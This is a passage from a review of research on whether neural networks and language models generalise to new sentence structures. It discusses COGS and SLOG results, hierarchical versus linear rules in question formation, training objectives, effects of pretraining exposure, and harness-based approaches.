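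In seven language models, vectors built with this formula came close to the real ones. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, McCoy and colleagues also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor. The model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This shows that the structure encoded in the vector affects the output, which a probe can't show. But the training data of large models contains many sentences like these, so the experiment leaves open whether a network would assign the right roles in a structure missing from its training data.

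Chen and colleagues found a hint that representing a sentence's structure might not be enough for a model to use it. The sentence changes that LLaMA3-8B seldom combined correctly in new pairs formed distinct clusters inside another model, Pythia-410M. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. Moisio and colleagues think that compositional representations are necessary for compositional behaviour but don't guarantee it, and that researchers understand too little about how these networks work internally to blame the Transformer's design.

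### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The probes and masks that succeeded had all learned from examples of the new structures. A more decisive test would use a method that learns only from familiar ones. Distributed Alignment Search is suitable. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) explains that it finds a direction in a network's vectors that changes the output in a chosen way when researchers alter it. Researchers could train a small Transformer on COGS and use familiar sentences to find the signal that determines which noun the model links to the verb. They could then read that signal in "The cake on the table burned", set it to "cake", and see whether the output changes.

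| Explanation | Signal before the change | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Surface shortcuts | Indicates "table" | Correct |
| Missing structural bias | Unreliable, because simple and modified subjects have no common representation | Often still wrong |
| Flaws in the tests | Already indicates "cake" | Still wrong until the notation changes |
| Computational limits | Correct in short sentences, worse with deeper nesting | Little change in short sentences |

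The explanation in the last row is the least certain. Wei's definition of structural generalisation deliberately does not specify where the ability comes from, so the complexity argument implies little about particular signals. The explanations in the first two rows can both be true, since a network may learn a shortcut because it lacks a structural bias. To distinguish them, researchers could copy the vectors for "the cake on the table" from a sentence where it is the object into one where it is the subject. If the network then linked "cake" to the verb, it would already have a representation of noun phrases that works in both positions, and the shortcut would be the better explanation.

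Yao and Koller's probes come closest to such a test, because some were trained only on familiar structures. These probes scored 0% on modified subjects, which counts against the idea that BART encoded the right answer in a familiar form but failed to output it correctly. The result doesn't rule that out, because the probes may have learned the nearest-noun rule from the same sentences.

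## Whether training alone can make a model prefer hierarchical rules

The systems that did best on modified subjects after training on COGS had a built-in way of combining phrases. Developers may not need to build this in if an ordinary network can learn to prefer rules about constituents. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility with a different task, turning statements into questions.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

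English speakers form a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "will", to the front, so "The dog will run" becomes "Will the dog run?" A learner could explain this example with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both also work for "The dog will chase the cat that can climb". They give different results when the subject contains a relative clause:

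```
Statement           [The dog [that can bark]] will run.

Linear rule         The first auxiliary is "can".
                    Can the dog that bark will run?

Hierarchical rule   The auxiliary of the main clause is "will".
                    Will the dog that can bark run?
```

Children learn the hierarchical rule even though they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the linear one. The linguist Noam Chomsky took this as evidence that people innately prefer hierarchical rules, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, and gives its own estimate of 0.22%.

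*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) used the task to test which networks share this preference. Each training example was a statement followed by a marker for whether to copy it or turn it into a question. Statements with a relative clause on the subject, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", appeared in training only with the copy marker. At test time, the network had to turn them into questions. These statements were less novel than the test sentences in COGS, where modified subjects never appear in training.

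Most networks almost never produced the whole question correctly, so McCoy and colleagues scored only its first word, because that word shows which auxiliary the network moved.

### Recurrent networks and tree-based networks

A network might favour the main auxiliary for some reason specific to questions, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, changing sentences from past to present tense. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject and gives "swims", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun and gives "swim". This linear rule closely resembles the nearest-noun shortcut on COGS.

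The table gives median accuracy over 100 runs on sentences where the rules give different answers. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler.

| Network | Questions: first word (%) | Tense: main verb (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with location-based attention | 78 | 0 |
| GRU with brackets marking the correct tree | 35 | 0 |
| Tree-based GRU with correct trees | 99 | 94 |
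| Tree-based GRU with wrong trees | 5 | 7 |

The third row shows that a network can follow the hierarchical rule in one task but not in another. Attention that chooses positions without using their content made the GRU move the main auxiliary most of the time, but in the tense task it always used the nearest noun. Only the tree-based network with correct trees followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. It builds a vector for each constituent from the vectors of its two parts, then generates the output by repeatedly splitting a vector in two. It also got 69% of complete questions right, while the other networks got close to none.

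McCoy and colleagues helped that network a lot by giving it the correct tree for both the statement and the question. The wrong trees, which always branched to the right, did not help it. Brackets were not enough for the ordinary GRU, much as correct trees in the input did not help BART with modified subjects. The tree-based design did not force the network to learn the hierarchical rule. When the training examples clearly supported one of the rules for questions, both kinds of GRU learned that rule perfectly, whichever it was. They differed in which rule they preferred when the examples fit both.

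### Transformers on four tasks

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) tested small three-layer Transformers on the question task. The Transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, with almost no variation between ten runs, while the median for one kind of GRU was 32.9%. The Transformers also followed linear rules when changing the tense of a sentence or making it negative.

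Petty and Frank's fourth task is closer to COGS because its output is a logical form. The training set included subjects like "the boy by the king" and objects like "himself", but never in the same sentence. For "The boy by the king sees himself", the correct output is `SEE(BOY, BOY) ∧ BY(BOY, KING)`. The Transformers usually produced a form in which the boy sees the king. Because the training set included modified subjects, they had learned to skip "the king" when identifying the subject, but they did not skip it when interpreting "himself". LSTMs without attention did better, with a median of 65.8%.

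Petty and Frank suggest that this preference for linear rules explains why Transformers do badly on tests like COGS, and that their success on other tests of grammar comes mainly from the size of their training sets.

### A preference that appears late

Petty and Frank had used early stopping, which also lowered Kim and Linzen's scores on COGS. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks for 300,000 steps. Accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off early. When early stopping would have ended training, the networks got fewer than 40% of the new questions and fewer than 50% of the new tense sentences right. Both scores then rose to an average of about 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect.

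Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking", the usual term for when a network starts to succeed on new data long after it has mastered its training data. Structural grokking also depended on the number of layers. Networks of intermediate depth did best, while those with two or ten layers seldom or never reached 80% accuracy. Some of the earlier Transformers may therefore have been too shallow or too deep.

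Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled building a tree. Networks of the best depth scored highest. But the trees that best matched the computation became more like the correct syntax in every network, including those that kept using the linear rule. As with BART, a network could represent a sentence's structure without relying on it.

Longer training did not have the same effect on COGS, where Csordás and colleagues' improved settings raised only the lexical scores.

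### Predicting the statement as well as the question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, point out another difference between the earlier studies. Petty and Frank used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which trains a network to predict only the output. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, which trains it to predict every token, including those of the input. Suppose the statement and its marker are tokens 1 to 11 and the question is tokens 12 to 21. The two objectives then minimise these sums, where `p` is the probability that the network gives to the right token:

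```
Language modelling      −log p(s1) − log p(s2 | s1) − ... − log p(s21 | s1 ... s20)
Sequence-to-sequence    −log p(s12 | s1 ... s11) − ... − log p(s21 | s1 ... s20)
```

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, with up to 24 passes through the data for most tasks. Only language modelling led to high scores on every task. It averaged about 75% on both questions and tense, and some runs reached 100%. For questions, they also varied the network's number of layers from two to 16 and other aspects of its size, but no other objective did as well. The closest was predicting only the output, using the same kind of network. It averaged 60% with 12 layers, and three of its five runs scored 100%.

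The training objective also affected recurrent networks. A GRU followed the hierarchical rule for questions after language modelling but not after sequence-to-sequence training, so McCoy and colleagues' results for recurrent networks may partly reflect the objective they used. Most of the networks that failed on COGS were also sequence-to-sequence models, so their objective may have contributed to the failure.

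Ahuja and colleagues then looked for both rules inside one network. They took a Transformer partway through training, when it got 30% of the new questions right, and switched off different sets of attention heads. With one set off, the network got all the new questions right, and with another off, it always followed the linear rule. They could find both kinds of subnetwork for most of training, even after the whole network mostly followed the hierarchical rule. When the training set included 10,000 examples that contradicted the linear rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork that used it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that switching off some attention heads barely changed accuracy on familiar inputs but raised or lowered it on new ones.

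### Why the hierarchical rule may be simpler

A rule that moves the first auxiliary seems simpler than one that refers to the main clause. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this changes when a network has to predict whole sentences, because a hierarchical grammar can describe many sentence types with fewer rules. To test the idea, they wrote competing grammars for a simple task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and scored each grammar with Bayes' rule:

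```
log p(grammar | data) = log p(grammar) + log p(data | grammar) + constant
```

The first term on the right is higher for grammars with fewer categories and rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the data better. Totals closer to zero are better.

| Sentence types in the data | Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
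| 120 | Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| 120 | Any word class may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |
| 12 | Hierarchical | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| 12 | Linear | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| 12 | Any word class may follow any other | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar, so the hierarchical grammar is better overall. With 12 types, the crudest grammar is best because there is too little variety to justify anything more elaborate. Consistent with this, transformers trained on the 120 types made the verb agree with its subject almost every time, while those trained on the 12 types showed no clear preference. This is encouraging evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one task and two main datasets, and nobody has shown that training actually involves this trade-off between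 fit and simplicity.

### The sentences that change the outcome

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that the preference for hierarchical rules depends on particular sentences in the copying task. They kept the same question examples, which fit both rules, and changed only the statements that the network had to copy. They trained 50 Transformers as language models on each version. If the copied statements had relative clauses on their subjects, most networks learned the hierarchical rule. If the relative clauses were only on objects, or if there was no copying task, all 50 networks failed to learn it.

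Qin and colleagues attribute this to the distance between subjects and verbs. A relative clause on a subject separates it from its verb by a varying number of words, so a network that has to predict the verb benefits from keeping track of clauses. When relative clauses come only at the end of a sentence, the network can usually rely on nearby words.

McCoy and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when they trained a GRU on both tasks at once. The question examples clearly supported the hierarchical rule, while the tense examples fit both rules. Once the two tasks used the same auxiliaries, the GRU's score on tense rose to 99%. However, the copying examples included sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", which directly show the kind of agreement that the tense task tests. McCoy and colleagues concluded that these sentences probably caused the improvement, rather than a general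 preference for hierarchical rules learned from the question examples.

The versions in which all 50 networks failed are the closest to COGS, because their training sets had no subjects with relative clauses. The successes on question formation do not contradict the failures on COGS, because in the successful experiments the network had already processed such subjects and only had to do something new with them.

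Qin and colleagues also found that the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, could determine how well a network handled new questions. All the networks were perfect on familiar sentences, but on new questions, some networks' accuracy swung up and down throughout training. Those that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures of copied statements, the same training set produced both results. An average of 75% may therefore not match any individual network's accuracy, and five or ten runs may be too few to show the full range.

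The variety of tree shapes in the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five shapes, networks applied the hierarchical rule only to shapes they had seen. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the general rule. But when 99% of the statements had no clause inside the subject, more variety in the remaining 1% made networks settle on the linear rule instead.

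### A small change to the architecture

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tried a compromise between an ordinary network and one that receives trees. They replaced some of a Transformer's attention with a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A parser can use a stack to put an unfinished phrase aside and return to it later. The network learned how to use the stack from the sentences alone. The most successful version could track many possible sequences of stack operations at once, so it wasn't limited to one analysis of the sentence.

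On average, this version gave the complete correct question a probability of 32%. DuSell and Cotterell compare this with the 0% typical of earlier work, although McCoy and colleagues' network, which was given correct trees, reached 69%. When changing tense, all the Transformers, with or without stacks, still favoured agreement with the nearest noun, so the stack did not produce a general preference for hierarchical rules.

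DuSell and Cotterell's ordinary Transformer also shows a problem with scoring only the first word. It began the new questions with the right auxiliary more often than the wrong one, but its complete outputs matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Murty and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues scored only the first word, so their results show which auxiliary the network moved but not whether it could write the rest of the question. Network size may explain part of the difference between the studies' results, since DuSell and Cotterell's networks had about 200,000 parameters and Ahuja and colleagues' had 18 million.

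### Training on something else first

Prior training can also give a network a preference without changing its design. The simplest version is to have the network predict words in ordinary sentences before it learns to form questions. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tried this with speech to children. This training made LSTMs slightly more likely to follow the hierarchical rule and Transformers less likely to. Language modelling as a separate stage therefore does not always help.

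Yang and colleagues trained networks on 10 to 100 million words of transcribed speech and simple text, then tested them on question formation and three other parts of English grammar for which children hear little direct evidence. The networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, but with more text they improved more slowly than children do. The researchers also tried three biases based on ideas about human learning, which improved the networks' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four target phenomena.

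If prior training teaches a network that language is hierarchical, the lesson should carry over to a new language. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested this with verb agreement. They trained small Transformers on a first language, with or without sentences that support the hierarchical rule, and then on English text with such sentences removed. Guessing would give 50% on the English test.

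| First language | Without supporting sentences (%) | With supporting sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The gains from other languages are tiny, and on a second, noisier test the German evidence lowered accuracy. Yamaguchi and colleagues then used English in both stages but gave every word piece a different number in the second, so that the vocabulary was new to the network, and the benefit disappeared. What the networks had learned about agreement was apparently tied to particular words rather than a general expectation about language.

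In *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond*, Lindemann (2025) taught a pretrained Transformer to transform syntax trees, using many program-generated examples, before fine-tuning it on the real task. Lindemann reports that this improved structural generalisation in semantic parsing and helped the model learn syntactic tasks from few examples. In a related experiment, Lindemann trained a Transformer to imitate simple machines that rewrite strings while moving between a fixed number of states. Its internal representations came to track the machines' states, although nothing in its training explicitly required this. Such training tasks can thus give a network a way of processing its input that it can use later. They do not show that it would learn this method from ordinary sentences, because Lindemann chose the tasks with the structure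 of language in mind.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni took a different approach called meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones from a few examples. Bruns reports that their Transformer, with three encoder and three decoder layers, scored above 99% on the lexical tests in COGS but 0% on the structural ones. Meta-learning can therefore almost eliminate errors with unfamiliar words while leaving a network unable to use familiar phrases in new positions.

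### What would settle the question

McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2020 that generalising as people do may require syntactic structure in the architecture. For question formation, this now looks too strong. Ordinary Transformers, and even a GRU, have learned to move the correct auxiliary from examples that didn't determine which rule applied to questions. Their bias toward the hierarchical rule came from the training objective and other sentences in the training set, not from an architecture designed around grammar.

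The claim has been neither proved nor refuted for the subject-modifier test. Every network in Qin and colleagues' experiments failed when the training set had no relative clauses on subjects. SLOG is harder for their explanation to account for. Its centre-embedded training sentences do contain subjects with relative clauses, yet Transformers still failed when the modified subject belonged to the main verb. There may have been too few of these sentences, or the sequence-to-sequence objective may have done little to make the networks learn from them.

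Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by training ordinary Transformers from scratch on SLOG to predict every token of both the sentence and its logical form. They would need to keep training long after the models got the familiar sentences right, try several depths, use about 50 random seeds and score the complete logical form. If a good share of the networks handled modified subjects, a built-in bias would not be necessary for this test either. If they all failed, that would support the claim that such a bias is necessary, but another training method could still succeed.

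A second version could add a copying task that includes sentences like "The cake on the table burned" without their logical forms. If networks succeeded only in this version, they would need to see a structure before they could interpret it, but they would not need to see its logical form.

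## Whether broader data and larger models remove the failure

In the question-formation experiments, networks learned the hierarchical rule only when their training data contained certain other sentences. Developers might therefore avoid failures on new structures by choosing better data, without changing the network. But no training set contains every possible sentence, so they would need to know which gaps cause failures.

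### Which gaps in the data matter

*Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022) proposes a rule for predicting which test items a model will get wrong. Under this rule, an item is hard if its correct output contains a small piece of structure that never occurred in training and doesn't closely resemble one that did.

They treat each output as a tree in which every function is the parent of its arguments. A local structure is a connected piece of this tree with two to four symbols, such as a function and one of its arguments, or two neighbouring arguments. One of their test sentences means that either the dogs outnumber the white animals or there is a dog. Its output has the form `or(gt(...), exists(find(dog)))`. In training, `exists` never appeared directly under `or`, so this pair is an unobserved local structure.

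An unobserved piece matters less if training contained a similar one. Two different pieces can be similar only if they have the same shape and differ in a single symbol. Their similarity then depends on how many neighbours the two symbols share. For example, suppose `exists` and `most` have occurred under exactly the same parents, but have only one of two possible arguments in common. The overlap is 100% for parents and 50% for arguments, so their similarity is 75%. The whole output is as easy as its least familiar piece:

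```
ease(output) = min over pieces s in the output of
               ( max over pieces t in training of similarity(s, t) )
```

To test the rule, Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and BART on semantic parsing datasets and tested them only on outputs that did not appear in training. The table shows how often a rule would rank an item that most models got right above one that most got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The first column of results uses whichever size of local structure worked best for each dataset, which slightly inflates the rule's score.

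| Dataset | Local structures | Adjacent symbols in the output string | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR (generated questions) | 93.3 | 88.5 | 49.7 |
| Overnight (generated questions) | 91.0 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| Overnight (human paraphrases) | 78.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Schema2QA (generated questions) | 81.6 | 69.7 | 43.4 |
| ATIS (human questions about flights) | 81.4 | 69.9 | 47.4 |

The models often made their first mistake where the rule suggests, at the second symbol of an unobserved pair. Among failures on outputs containing such a pair, this happened in 76.5% of cases on COVR and in 28% to 45% on the other datasets.

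Bogin and colleagues also used the rule to make tests harder. They removed a function–argument pair from the COVR training data, along with every similar pair. Average accuracy on the removed items was 19.7%, compared with 94.6% on an ordinary split that withheld whole output patterns. When they left half of the similar pairs in the training data, accuracy was 92.6%. A model evidently doesn't need to see every combination, as long as it sees some similar ones.

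All four models were right or wrong together on 75% to 87% of the items, far more than chance would produce. Bogin and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends mostly on the item and the training set, and only a little on the model. However, all four were pretrained sequence-to-sequence Transformers, and the comparison included no structure-aware parser like AM-Parser. The rule also worked for a system with an LSTM decoder, though usually less well.

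They did not apply the rule to COGS, and it seems to fit the structural tests in COGS rather badly. In the variable-free notation, the output for "A cat on a mat ate a fish" is `eat(agent=cat(nmod.on=mat), theme=fish)`. The only new piece is an agent with a modifier, and training contains the similar case of a theme with a modifier. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is a theme, so the modified theme is already familiar from training. A phrase nested twelve levels deep mostly repeats pieces that already occur at depth two. Under the rule, all these sentences should be fairly easy, yet networks fail on them.

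One likely reason is that the rule is based only on the output, a limitation that Bogin and colleagues acknowledge. A modified subject is also new in the input, where the modifier comes before the verb. The rule also does not account for how many pieces a model must combine. Output length predicted nothing in their datasets, but it clearly matters on SLOG.

### Supplying the missing structures

If unfamiliar local structures cause errors, it makes sense to choose training examples that cover as many local structures as possible. Bogin and colleagues did this by repeatedly picking a local structure that the chosen examples lacked and adding a random example that contained it. On three datasets, and for almost every training set size, models trained on these examples did at least as well on new structures as models trained on a random selection. This works only if the pool of available examples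 contains the missing local structures. In COGS the pool has no modified subjects, so no selection method could supply them.

Data augmentation avoids this failure by generating new training examples. Qiu and colleagues' network reached 100% on COGS this way. They generated the examples with a synchronous grammar, which builds a sentence and its logical form together. If a rule lets any noun phrase take a modifier, the grammar will produce sentences with modified subjects, each paired with the correct meaning.

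But the network was no longer generalising to a new structure, because the grammar had already supplied examples of it. If the network had learned from those examples that nesting can continue indefinitely, it should have handled deeper nesting than they contained, but Yao and Koller report that it did not. Augmentation is still useful in practice because a developer can decide in advance how much depth an application needs. However, it requires a grammar that already assigns the right meanings to unannotated sentences.

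Much simpler changes are enough for individual words. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues changed the mix of training examples in SCAN in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), and ordinary networks learned to use a word like "jump" almost perfectly in new commands after a single exposure. The closest equivalent for sentence structure is Moisio and colleagues' use of more varied noun phrases, described earlier, which improved scores on modified subjects but did not solve the problem.

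### What pretraining may already have supplied

Pretraining text is the broadest training data, and it makes tests like COGS hard to interpret. As with Llama 2 in the translation tests, a pretrained model was probably trained on millions of modified subjects before fine-tuning, so a correct answer could come from a general rule or from earlier examples of the same structure.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured a version of this problem for single words. COGS shows "hedgehog" only as a subject, but C4, the web text on which T5 was pretrained, almost certainly contains it as an object too. The researchers replaced such words with invented strings like "bahufowu", after checking that C4 did not contain them. In a second version, they used new tokens added to T5's vocabulary,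 so the model had not seen even parts of the words before.

They also made a control test that used the same words in new sentences but kept them in the positions they had held in training. These are the percentages of correct outputs for T5-base:

| Restricted words | All 21 tests | 18 lexical tests | Control: familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 83 | 96 | 97 |
| Invented strings | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
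| New tokens, random starting vectors | 32 | 37 | 79 |
| New tokens, average of existing vectors | 6 | 7 | 38 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated T5's ability to generalise by 14 to 19 points with the invented strings, and by about 51 points with the new tokens. The control test complicates the first figure, because T5 did no worse on invented strings in new positions than on those in familiar ones. It had trouble with the strings wherever they appeared. But with new tokens, accuracy dropped from 79% in familiar positions to 37% in new ones, which is a real failure to generalise.

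Lost exposure may not fully explain that failure. Kim and colleagues gave the new tokens to a smaller T5 with no pretraining, and it scored 75%, compared with 28% for the fully pretrained version. If the tokens merely removed an unfair advantage, the two should have scored about the same. Pretraining seems to have made the network depend on word vectors of a certain kind, which the new tokens lacked. Scores did not fall steadily as pretraining increased, with 52% after 50 million tokens of pretraining and 79% after 100 million.

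*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with other words, in which accuracy fell drastically for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch. So the replacement words were not harder in themselves. But Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on computer code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS. Such models can't have gained much from seeing the withheld English combinations. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, so the benefit depends on some similarity between the pretraining data and the task data.

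Replacing words does nothing to hide a structure. "The bahufowu on the table burned" still has a modified subject. To withhold the structure, researchers would have to search the entire pretraining text and remove every example, which Kim and colleagues left to future work. They did, however, report how T5 models of increasing size handled the three structural tests without any replacements:

| Model | 18 lexical tests (%) | 3 structural tests (%) |
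|---|---|---|
| T5-base, no pretraining | 51.1 | 0.0 |
| T5-base | 96.3 | 5.3 |
| T5-large | 97.1 | 0.0 |
| T5-XL | 82.9 | 0.1 |
| T5-XXL | 97.4 | 0.6 |

T5 must have read a great many modified subjects in English, but it still could not write their meanings in the unfamiliar notation that COGS uses. A low score therefore doesn't show that a pretrained model fails to understand the English sentence. A high score is also weak evidence that the model learned a rule, because it may have seen the tested structures during pretraining.

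In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) found that larger models were much less likely to rely on the word-overlap heuristic that HANS exposes, and they trace the difference to the pretrained models. Larger models can therefore do better on some tests where small networks take shortcuts, even though the larger T5 models failed on COGS.

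### Large models in 2025 and 2026

T5 and the first LLaMA are too old and too small to show what current models can do, but they are still the usual points of comparison. In April 2026, Wei compared a new system on SLOG with the scores Li and colleagues published for these two models in 2023, and gave no score for any newer large model. It remains unclear how the strongest models of late 2026 would score on SLOG's 17 structures.

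Most recent experiments use prompting instead of fine-tuning, giving the model instructions or a few worked examples before it solves new items. A structure missing from the prompt may still be familiar to the model, so the exposure problem is at least as serious as with fine-tuning. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov et al., 2022) extended least-to-most prompting to semantic parsing by having a model split each sentence into phrases before building the output in stages. As with SCAN, the prompts demonstrated how to take a sentence apart.

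Asking a model to reason step by step does not always help. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested prompting methods on a set of tasks that includes SCAN and COGS. On three of the tasks, asking for a chain of thought lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 0.2 to 16.8 points and GPT-4o's by 0.5 to 15.2 points. Neither is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so these results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

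*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses COGS and three other datasets to compare ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good complete answers. Its main results are limited because they give only one overall score for COGS, which mostly reflects the lexical tests.

Studies can also use different notation. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes COGS-QL, a version of COGS for prompting large models. It replaces the original logical forms with a much simpler notation, which makes the task a purer test of combining phrases, but researchers can't compare the scores directly with those on the original dataset.

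### Tests on other kinds of composition

Some newer studies don't use sentences. *COGITAO* (2025) tests models on visual puzzles in which they apply transformations, such as shifting or rotating an object, to a coloured grid. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did reasonably well on familiar combinations of transformations and on grids with new sizes or objects, but much worse on new combinations. They did better when the prompt named each transformation in plain words rather than arbitrary codes, which suggests that they used what they already knew about words like "rotate".

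Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, tried to remove the exposure problem by withholding nothing. They showed models all 16 examples of a small made-up task and asked for a program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters with two possible values per letter, and each output is a grid of 16 points. Every letter controls four of the points. A program that has found this rule needs eight entries, one per letter value, each linking one letter to four points:

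```
Program that uses the rule    8 entries  × (1 letter  +  4 points)  =   40
Program that lists examples   16 entries × (4 letters + 16 points)  =  320
```

The score runs from 100 for a program of size 40 to 0 for one of size 320, with a penalty for each example the program gets wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 for square blocks, 27 for columns and 1 for randomly scattered points. On the scattered points, its programs were almost always correct, averaging 0.07 wrong examples, but their average size was 318 because they simply listed the examples.

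This is a real example of what Goodale and Mascarenhas described with their four-sentence language, where a stored list gives perfect behaviour without a rule. The best of the 11 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored only 10 on the scattered points, although the rule was just as compositional as the one for rows. A model may also have given a safe list instead of a risky rule, so a low score does not prove that it could not find the rule.

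### New pairs of sentence changes

Among recent studies of large models, Chen and colleagues' comes closest to the original question because it uses English sentences and withholds some combinations from training. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B to rewrite sentences using ten kinds of change, each with its own letter. One kind moves a modifier out of the subject, turning "The book on the table disappeared" into "The book disappeared on the table". The test included two pairs of familiar changes that never appeared together in training.

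The table gives results for the more successful fine-tuning method, which adjusted about 0.5% of the model's parameters. An output counted as a partial match if it shared at least 80% of its words with the correct answer.

| Task | Exact match (%) | Partial match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One change | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| Familiar pair | 0.0 | 87.0 |
| Familiar pair, with the result of the first change | 82.7 | 84.6 |
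| New pair | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| New pair, with the result of the first change | 4.9 | 9.9 |

The model scored 0% on the pairs it had practised as well as on new pairs, so the 0% on new pairs is not clear evidence of a specific failure to combine familiar changes. Counting partial matches doesn't help much either. "She can swim" and "Can she swim?" contain the same words, so a model that only copied the first would pass.

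The more informative comparison includes the result of the first change. In it, accuracy fell from 82.7% on familiar pairs to 4.9% on new ones. When Chen and colleagues trained the model without these intermediate sentences, the figures were 74.4% and 8.5%. The model's poor performance with the first step already done is strange, since it could carry out single changes 96% of the time. Perhaps it failed to work out what an unfamiliar pair of letters meant. If so, it failed because of a new combination in the instruction, and the experiment provides less evidence about sentence structure than it first seems to. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning on small amounts of data.

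### Letting a program do the combining

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (November 2026) write in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that modern language models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, even though they can solve tasks beyond human ability. They propose improving the harness, the software around a model that decides what text the model sees and what tools it can use.

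Zhang and colleagues' main example is the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long input outside the model, in a programming environment. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a separate model call and combines the answers. Suppose the task is to classify the questions in a long list and count how many there are of each type. The main model can send out short batches and add up the results in code. A list eight times as long needs more batches, but each call still receives a short list of a familiar kind. They call this being "locally in-distribution".

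Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and then tested it on tasks two to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, training inputs had at most 64,000 tokens and test inputs had two to four million. With a recursive harness, results on the long tasks closely followed results on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. The harness also helped the model transfer a skill to new material, for example from classifying questions to detecting spam. A later 27-billion-parameter version was trained on simplified imitations of the real tasks. On difficult long-input tests, it did 26.9% better on average than its base model in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

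Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on long inputs but not on new sentence structures. It still resembles AM-Parser's approach, because in both systems a program reliably combines the pieces that a network has processed. Their model learns how to divide the task, whereas AM-Parser's designers fixed the operations in advance.

The same idea could work for the cake example. One call would interpret "the cake on the table", a second would interpret "it burned", and a program would combine the results. Both parts have familiar structures. But the system first has to recognise "the cake on the table" as a unit, and a model that cuts after "the cake on" or treats "the table burned" as a clause will pass on the wrong pieces. A harness would combine the parts reliably, but the network would still have to find them, and the small networks failed at that step.

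### A model that has never seen the construction

None of these experiments can show whether a large model learned a rule or saw similar sentences in pretraining, because nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contained. This can matter a great deal, as Peng, Uselis and colleagues found in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. They studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, using synthetic data in which they knew whether each combination had occurred in training. Accuracy fell steadily as more of the combinations were new. A benchmark that mixes old and new combinations would hide that decline.

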